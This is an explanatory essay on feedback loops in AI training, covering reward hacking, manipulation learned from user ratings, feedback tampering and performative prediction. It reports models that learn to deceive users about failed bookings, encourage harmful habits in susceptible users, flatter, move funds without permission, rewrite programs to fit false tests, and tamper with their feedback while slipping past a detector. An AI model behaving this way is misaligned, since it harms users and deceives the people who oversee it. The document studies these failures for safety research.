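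Independent reward models didn't solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four public ones that preferred answers without the word when the content was similar. Best-of-n selection with these models still made the word more common, as in the cooking example when w₂ is zero.

Reward models designed to resist reward hacking limited the trait only when they also limited the improvement in quality. With two of them, the trait appeared in at most 59% and 67% of answers, but the trained models' win rates against the starting model reached only 64% and 70%. With a third, the win rate exceeded 90%, but the trait appeared in practically every answer. Collecting new comparisons from the trained model and starting again eventually suppressed the trait too, but it also slowed the improvement in quality. A reward model that rewards the trait less will tend to reward the accompanying quality less too,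 unless some comparisons separate the two.

### When the rater is the user

Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's prompts, and the model has no information about the raters. When users rate their own conversations, the model can adapt its answers to the person who will rate them.

Suppose 2% of users would give a thumbs-up to an answer that encourages a harmful habit, and the rest would give it a thumbs-down. With ratings of +1 and −1, the answer's average rating is −0.96. If the model can't tell the groups apart, training discourages the answer. If the conversation reveals which group the user belongs to, the answer gets +1 from the 2%, and training encourages it for them. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the response to a prompt does not depend on the rewards for other prompts, so being rare does not protect these users, though it does give the training process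 fewer examples to learn from.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users in four settings. They started with a safety-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers then trained the model on answers with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

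| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a therapy chatbot | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful | A pleasant first experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
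| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds. Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful after the same kind of training.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad answers. Williams and colleagues thought this was least realistic in the therapy setting, so they repeated that experiment with only a few susceptible users. A short background text described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in them while answering the others appropriately. It could also learn to tell the two groups apart when the text didn't call anyone gullible.

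Such a model is hard to detect with general tests. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the version trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored about the same as the original model. A benchmark is unlikely to trigger the behaviour if its prompts lack the cues that identify these users.

### Safety training and a judge

To try to prevent the harm, Williams and colleagues first added standard safety data to each round of training. Even when this made up as much as 75% of the data, it had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But it improved the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the model had become safer.

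They also used GPT-4o mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from learning to claim false successes, but the model instead learned to question whether the trip was a good idea, which is harder to recognise as dishonest. In the therapy and political settings, the judge could recognise most of the bad answers, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that the judge let through.

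Reading the model's reasoning might not expose the problem either. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer.

### From simulated to real users

These experiments show what training on exploitable ratings can produce, but not how many real people would give such ratings or how easily a model could recognise those people. The researchers wrote the prompts that determined what the simulated users liked, and they call the setting about trying something harmful unrealistic. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of users reacts in this way. That seems plausible, but real users of this kind may be harder to recognise from their messages than the simulated users were from a background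 text.

The human study by Wen and colleagues, which Williams and colleagues cite as support, is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2024 because its training was flawed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the original training, and the model ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time and arguing for it.

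Better evidence about real users comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the company's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. About 0.1% of messages get one. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter assistant, giving predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and keeping the weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) the same. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version with a weight of 0, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. If the starting rate was about 0.1%, the larger gain is roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 messages.

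The reward model correctly predicted which answers users would heart, but hearts were an incomplete measure of a good answer. The versions trained for hearts scored lower on helpfulness and safety than the version trained without this reward, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts increased. The reward model also sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely heart a refusal.

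Too much training on this reward also produced repeated goodbyes such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart when they end a pleasant conversation, so hearts and goodbyes occur together in the data. As with the brand of pan, the reward can't distinguish a goodbye that follows a good conversation from one the assistant adds to get a heart.

The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone, which is much milder than the behaviour of the models trained on simulated users. This change resembles the GPT-4o update, in which OpenAI also used ratings from users. But an average reaction rate can't show whether a model treats a small group differently, so it is still unclear whether models trained on feedback from real users target some of them.

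### Can a model change the rater's judgment?

A model could also get better ratings by changing what the rater believes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities tested how well current models can change people's beliefs. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again.

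Elite debaters moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

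The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from the amount of information it gave. It wrote 294 words per message, and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a good predictor of its effect on opinions, and a better one than the number of accurate claims.

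Study participants could barely tell whether their partner was making things up. Their suspicion had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of claims that were inaccurate. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. If a developer used ratings of that feeling as a reward, training could favour answers with many claims, whether or not they were true.

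Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, it had no detectable effect on a new donation decision. But a short-lived effect can still influence a rating that someone gives immediately after reading an answer.

The researchers told the models to persuade and gave them a strategy that had worked in earlier research, so the study measured what models can do on request. It did not compare a model before and after training on human feedback, so it does not show that such training makes models persuasive. The participants' tasks, judging political positions and deciding on donations, also differ from checking a program or comparing two summaries. The results do make it more plausible that a model could move its raters' judgments if training rewarded it for doing so.

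### Asking about an action that the agent didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers agents that can interfere with their own feedback, for example by altering where it is stored. As one response, it proposes changing which action the feedback is about.

1. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy.
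2. It takes the first action, which may affect the feedback that follows.
3. A supervisor says how much she approves of the second action, called the query.
4. Training uses this answer to make the query more or less likely in future.

Suppose an assistant can either do its job or flatter the user. The user would rate the job 1 and flattery 0, but after being flattered she adds 5 to her next rating. In ordinary training, she rates the action just taken, so the job gets 1 and flattery gets 5. With decoupled approval, she rates an action chosen independently of the one taken. If the assistant flatters half the time, her good mood adds an average of 2.5 to the ratings of both actions. The job then averages 3.5 and flattery 2.5, so the original difference of 1 remains.

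In general, let d(k) be the true approval of query k, let c be the distortion caused by the action taken, and let g(k) be the gradient that makes k more likely. The average update is

E[(d(k) + c) · g(k)] = E[d(k) · g(k)] + E[c] · E[g(k)]

The equation separates c from g(k) because the agent draws the two actions independently. The last term is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to one, which makes the gradients cancel on average. Therefore, only the true approval affects the average direction of training.

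Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks records the feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing the blocks. The table compares the versions that use policy gradients, a common way of training agents, with ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average task reward |
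|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent trained with decoupled approval tampered at the same rate as an agent whose feedback was secure, so that moving the blocks gained it nothing. But most of the improvement over ordinary training came from using approval, rather than from decoupling it. An agent trained on approval looks only one step ahead, so it has no reason to walk over to the blocks to push them later. The detector worked well on agents that hadn't trained against it, but an agent that had learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

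The method requires more of the supervisor, who has to judge an action without seeing its results. Because the agent doesn't plan ahead, she also has to consider the action's long-term consequences. In the experiments, a network trained on the true rewards replaced the supervisor over roughly 100 million steps. No person could give that much feedback, although Uesato and colleagues point to other approval methods that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

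The proof also assumes that the distortion is the same for every query. Suppose flattery makes the user more tolerant of flattery but doesn't change her opinion of anything else. If the assistant flatters with probability p, the flattery query now earns 5p on average and the job still earns 1, so training favours flattery once p exceeds 20%. Uesato and colleagues call actions like this self-aggrandizing and suspect the method can still work when such actions are rare.

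Decoupling can't fix errors in the approval itself. A user who can't see that a booking failed may approve of a false success message, whether or not the assistant has sent it. Decoupling also wouldn't remove the brand of pan from the cooking answers, because the careful answers deserve their high ratings. A rater has to read an unsent answer to judge it, so a persuasive argument can still influence her approval. The method is better suited to actions with side effects, such as deleting an error message from a log before the supervisor reads it.

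## What happens when the system's actions change the inputs and the people?

Decoupled approval is meant to stop an agent's actions from distorting the next rating. But over months of use, a system can also change which inputs arrive, what the correct answers are and how well people judge them. For example, if a news service recommends mostly angry articles, its calmer readers may leave, and the system then learns only from the readers who stay.

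*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. One example is a recommender whose owners judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve by making better predictions, or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. If calm readers leave, the mix of users changes, which is a covariate shift. If a reader sees so many false stories that she starts to believe and click on them, the correct prediction for the same person changes, which is a concept shift.

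Such shifts can be good. A collision warning that works prevents the crashes it predicts. But Krueger and colleagues also cite a model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for other patients. Their risk was lower because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If doctors had trusted the prediction and treated them less, their risk would have risen and the prediction would have become false.

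### The same reward, a different training method

Whether a system learns to exploit such shifts depends on more than its reward. Krueger and colleagues tested this with an agent that repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward but subtracts 1 from the reward at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The designers set the agent to maximise only its present reward, so it should defect. Cooperating represents the unwanted strategy of changing the environment now to get more reward later.

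Ordinary learning methods mostly defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of an agent and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward was unchanged. Agents that happened to cooperate tended to be in better environments, so they scored well and were copied. Q-learning, a common method, failed the test even without this selection: in three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

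They also simulated a news recommender. Seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked the top article visited less often. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a test on a weak system could miss it. Because the researchers built the shifts into the simulation, it can't show how much real recommenders change their readers.

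As a remedy, they moved the copies between environments so that no copy benefited from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### When does repeated retraining settle?

Developers commonly respond to changing inputs by retraining on newer data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study the effects of this retraining when the model itself causes the change. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

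Suppose a hospital's doctors order 10 head scans a day. The hospital starts using a model to predict daily orders, and managers reserve that many slots. The open slots encourage doctors to order more, so orders now average 10 plus half the prediction. The first model predicts 10, which raises orders to 15. After retraining, the model predicts 15, and orders rise to 17.5. With more retraining, the predictions settle at 20, because a prediction of 20 leads to an average of 20 orders.

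The model is then accurate, but that doesn't mean 20 scans a day are better for anyone than 10. The extra scans may find tumours earlier, or they may only cost money and worry people. A developer who looked at prediction errors would see the same result in both cases.

The predictions settle because each additional predicted scan adds only half a scan to the orders. If each added 1.1 scans, the predictions would keep growing. If each removed one scan, the predictions would alternate between 10 and 0.

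For the general case, let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ be the loss. Each retraining chooses

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data points can move, on average, when the parameters change by a distance of 1. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ in every direction, so that the best parameters are clearly defined, and β limits how fast its gradient changes with the parameters or the data. With squared error in the scan example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds. By the theorem, each retraining also multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the example, this factor is 0.5, and the distance falls from 10 to 5 to 2.5.

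If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. For example, if all drivers avoid a road when an app predicts a jam there, and all take it when the app predicts clear traffic, each prediction is wrong and each retraining reverses it. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), most earlier work on convergence assumes that small changes in predictions lead to small changes in the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that the theorem gives no guarantee unless all of its conditions hold. Deep networks generally violate the curvature condition, so the theorem can help identify what might go wrong when they are retrained, but it doesn't guarantee that retraining will settle.

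### Stable, accurate and still bad

A stable model is the best one for the data it has produced, but a different model might have produced data that were easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that result from its own use. They illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction.

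The same calculation works for loans. In an invented example, 70% of a group of borrowers default if the bank predicts 50%, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the true rate by 0.2 points. Retraining settles at a prediction of 75%, which matches the true rate. A model that predicts 83% is less well calibrated, since the true rate is then only 77%, but it has a lower average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188) because more people default, which makes the outcomes easier to predict. A bank that compared the models by their error in use would therefore choose the one that causes more defaults.

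Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close to each other when the data depend only weakly on the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that when the dependence is stronger, the only stable model can be the worst one available, even if retraining reliably converges to it.

A bookshop, for example, might make a profit of zθ − θ²/2 from poetry, where θ is the amount of poetry it stocks and z is customers' interest, which averages 0.75θ because people buy what they see. If the shop takes last month's interest as given, the best stock is θ = z, or three quarters of last month's stock. It therefore cuts its stock every month until it sells no poetry and earns nothing. A constant stock of θ = 1 would have earned 0.25 a month.

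### Errors that leave no record

Retraining also depends on which cases receive labels. A bank finds out whether people repay the loans it grants, but never whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A system that learns only from referred inputs has this same "selective labels problem" with the inputs it accepts, and audits solve it only slowly.

Suppose 1,000 scans arrive each day, and 0.5% of them show a new disease that the detector always scores as familiar, so the system accepts all five. If people audit 1% of accepted scans, they can expect to label the first case of the new disease after about 20 days. If they audit 10%, the expected wait falls to about two days, but they have to label about 100 scans a day instead of 10.

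These figures are averages. With audits of 1%, there is a 37% chance that after 20 days nobody has seen any of the about 100 scans the system has misread. It takes 60 days to have a 95% chance of at least one label.

Incomplete records can also strengthen an initial bias. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes work by Ensign and others on software that predicts where crime will occur. Suppose two districts have the same crime rate, and every day the police patrol the district with more recorded crime and record one crime there. If the records start at 11 and 10, they stand at 111 and 10 after 100 days. Every entry is correct, but one district appears eleven times as dangerous as the other. Sending some patrols at random would reveal the error if the police also accounted for how often they had visited each district.

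### Reward hacking without retraining

A language model's outputs can also change its inputs within a single task. An agent acts, reads the result and tries again, so each attempt becomes part of the next input. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure that can result. Over several rounds, a model improves on a measurable goal at the expense of unstated ones, even though its weights don't change. In one experiment, a model rewrote social media posts to get more engagement, and the posts also became more toxic. In another, an agent that lacked the money for a payment moved funds from a different account without permission.

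To notice this, someone needs a measure that the model isn't working towards. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) uses human ratings as that measure in a test where one language model grades an essay and another rewrites it.

In a newer experiment, *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models programming problems with a few example tests. They swapped the expected results of two tests, so that no correct program could pass both. After each attempt, the model saw one test its program had failed and could revise the program, up to eight times. Hidden correct tests measured whether the program really worked.

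All six models got worse over the rounds, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. For most, the largest drop came at the first revision, when they changed a working program to fit a false test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse on the altered problems but kept improving on the original ones. GPT-5 tended to alternate between fitting its program to a false test and undoing the change when a correct test failed.

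Models rarely added a special case just to pass a false test. For most of them, the commonest error was to reinterpret the problem so that the false test seemed right, which accounted for 40% to 70% of the errors. Such a program is harder to recognise as wrong, because it looks like an honest solution to a slightly different problem. (GPT-5 did the sorting, and it agreed with the researchers on 47 of 50 examples.)

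These models were arguably only doing what they were told. A programmer who writes a test usually means it, and a model that ignored tests would be useless. Chen and colleagues' attempt at a remedy supports this point. Training a model with 8 billion parameters to revise programs had increased the number of errors of this kind from 229 to 855. Adding examples with false tests to the training reduced it to 85. The model's success rate on the altered problems then rose over the rounds from 47.7% to 50.5%, whereas without these examples it had fallen from 47.0% to 41.4%. But the model also did slightly worse on a separate set of normal problems, which the researchers attribute to greater caution about all feedback, so an assistant that resists mistaken corrections may also resist valid ones.

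### Observed and hidden rewards in small worlds

These failures are easier to measure in a world small enough for the designer to write down the true goal. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts a set of grid puzzles from 2017 into text. In each puzzle, the agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden score measures how well it did what the designer intended.

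In one puzzle, the agent should water tomatoes, but it can also use a bucket that makes all the tomatoes look watered. This closely fits the idea of a system that changes its own inputs. GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4 on this puzzle. In another puzzle, a boat race, the agent should complete laps but gets a reward for crossing arrows on the track. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over a single arrow.

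The prompts didn't mention the goal, so part of the gap may reflect a misunderstanding. Çağatan and Zhao tested this by telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in the boat race. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, but a version of the model that reasons at length scored 48 without being told. A high score can also be an accident. In a puzzle about accepting shutdown, the reasoning model did very well because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect.

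The researchers then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. In the boat race, the two largest reached an observed reward of about 22, but their hidden score ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. Another puzzle has a forbidden shortcut that lowers the agent's observed reward only when a supervisor is present. On that puzzle, the hidden score of the models below 14 billion parameters stayed near 0 as their observed reward rose. The 14-billion-parameter model's hidden score rose to about 25 and its observed reward to about 40, so the gap narrowed but did not close. The largest model's runs on both puzzles ended before training had settled.

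Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to how quickly the models found a rewarding strategy. After finding the shortcut, a model rarely tried the safe route, so training had nothing better to reinforce. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this, and a longer memory and more precise credit for individual steps didn't help either. They also trained the models on two puzzles where the observed reward matched the true goal. In one, which changes the position of the lava after training, models of every size succeeded. In the other, the agent had to reach a goal on an island, but most models learned to walk into the water. This ended the attempt, and because the agent lost a point with every step, ending early scored better than wandering for a long time. Only one run of the largest model came close to the maximum score. The puzzles are much simpler than real tasks, but they suggest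 that a correct reward doesn't help much if the model never finds the behaviour the reward is meant to reinforce.

### Do people's judgments change too?

The remedies so far depend on people who can tell when the system is wrong, and working with the system may change how well they can do this.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports several experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In one, people saw groups of faces and decided whether the faces were on average more sad or happy. They answered "sad" about 53% of the time. An AI trained on their answers exaggerated this bias and answered "sad" about 65% of the time. Other people who then saw the AI's answers became more likely to answer "sad" themselves. The effect was stronger than when people saw other people's answers, and participants often underestimated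 how much the AI had influenced them.

These were short tasks with deliberately ambiguous pictures, and people may be harder to sway on questions they know well. In another of the experiments, an accurate AI improved people's judgments. But even a small effect matters if people's new answers become training data for the next model.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) suggests that skill can change as well. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the difference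 runs from about 2 to 10 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

But the study was observational, and something else may have changed between the two periods. The centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed. Even if the AI was the cause, the doctors may have paid less attention when the usual markings were missing, rather than lost any skill. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, and then tested them all without it, could separate some of these explanations.

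A similar decline among radiologists would weaken audits, because the recorded false positive rate is too low when experts miss unknown inputs that look familiar.

### Preferences that the system can alter

Retesting can show that an expert's skill has declined, because the expert will be right less often. Changes in preferences are harder to assess, because there may be no independent answer to check them against. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. When she later tells it to ignore this and order fast food, the assistant has to choose which instruction to follow.

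The problem gets worse if the assistant can influence her preferences. Carroll and colleagues write the reward as R_θ(s, a, s′), where s is the situation, a the system's action and s′ the next situation. The new element is θ, the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and with it the standard by which she judges those actions.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he rates this action −100, but it turns him into a believer, who rates it +100. If we score each action by Bob's opinion at the time, three such actions earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. For any period longer than two steps, the best policy by this measure is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

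Other ways of counting have problems too. Carroll and colleagues compare eight.

| Whose preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Her final ones | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Her initial ones | Can prevent her from changing her mind |
| Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
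| Hers at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often allows little beyond inaction |
| Hers now, looking only one step ahead | Permits clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it |
| All she could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

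A system that follows a person's initial preferences can't gain by changing them, but it isn't necessarily safe. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him a believer and pull him back if he begins to doubt. Following initial preferences can also make a person unhappy later. Suppose Derek most wants to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. The system would push him into poetry and keep him there.

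Carroll and colleagues say that standard RLHF resembles the second row because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. Making a system look less far ahead removes some incentives to influence people but can create others. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks immediately and loses people's trust only later.

Which row is right is a question of values, so better mathematics can't settle it. Suppose Bob's system introduces him to exercise instead of conspiracy theories. He hates it at first, comes to love it, and gives the same ratings of −100 and +100. Many people would now approve of the influence. The two cases are formally identical, so the reason for treating them differently has to come from a view about which changes in a person are legitimate. A designer who chooses a training objective has already taken such a view, perhaps without noticing.

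The usual approach is to ask what people would want if they were informed and had reflected. This helps with Bob, who would presumably reject the conspiracies if he were better informed. It helps less if the system also supplies the information and takes part in the reflection. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it, and an assistant may only need to make compromises that people find acceptable.

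### Is it enough to align the model?

Großmann concludes from such feedback effects that aligning a model is not enough. Even a system that meets an agreed standard can cause harm once it interacts with people, institutions and other systems. He adds that the standard can also shift, because widespread use of AI may change the values people use to judge it.

His policing example is weaker support for this than it seems. Software that sends patrols wherever recorded crime is highest was arguably never aligned with the goal of reducing crime fairly, and random patrols would be a technical improvement. One could say the same of every harmful feedback loop, that an aligned system would have avoided it. Großmann replies that this makes the claim impossible to test, since any bad outcome would count as proof of misalignment. He wants developers to set the standard in advance, based on what they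 could know at the time. This is reasonable, but after the work on performative prediction, developers can know about many feedback loops in advance and include them in the standard.

The argument is stronger where no single action is wrong. An assistant that helps one citizen write a comment on a proposed law does no harm and is probably useful. If it helps a million people do this at almost no cost, the office that reads the comments may stop functioning. Refusing individual requests would be a poor solution, and the office may have to change how it takes comments.

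Großmann also cites experiments in which groups of AI agents behaved worse than single agents. In one by Shen and others, multi-agent organisations reached business goals more effectively but did worse on ethical criteria. He acknowledges that none of these experiments shows that the individual agents were fully aligned to begin with. They are evidence that today's safety training doesn't reliably carry over to groups, which is a weaker claim than saying that alignment itself can't carry over.

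He accepts that developers can meet narrow goals under restricted conditions, and he does not think alignment research is useless. He advises continuing to measure a system's effects after release instead of relying on a single certificate. For the hospital, this would mean auditing accepted scans, testing radiologists regularly without the AI, and checking whether patients are better off with 20 scans a day than they were with 10.
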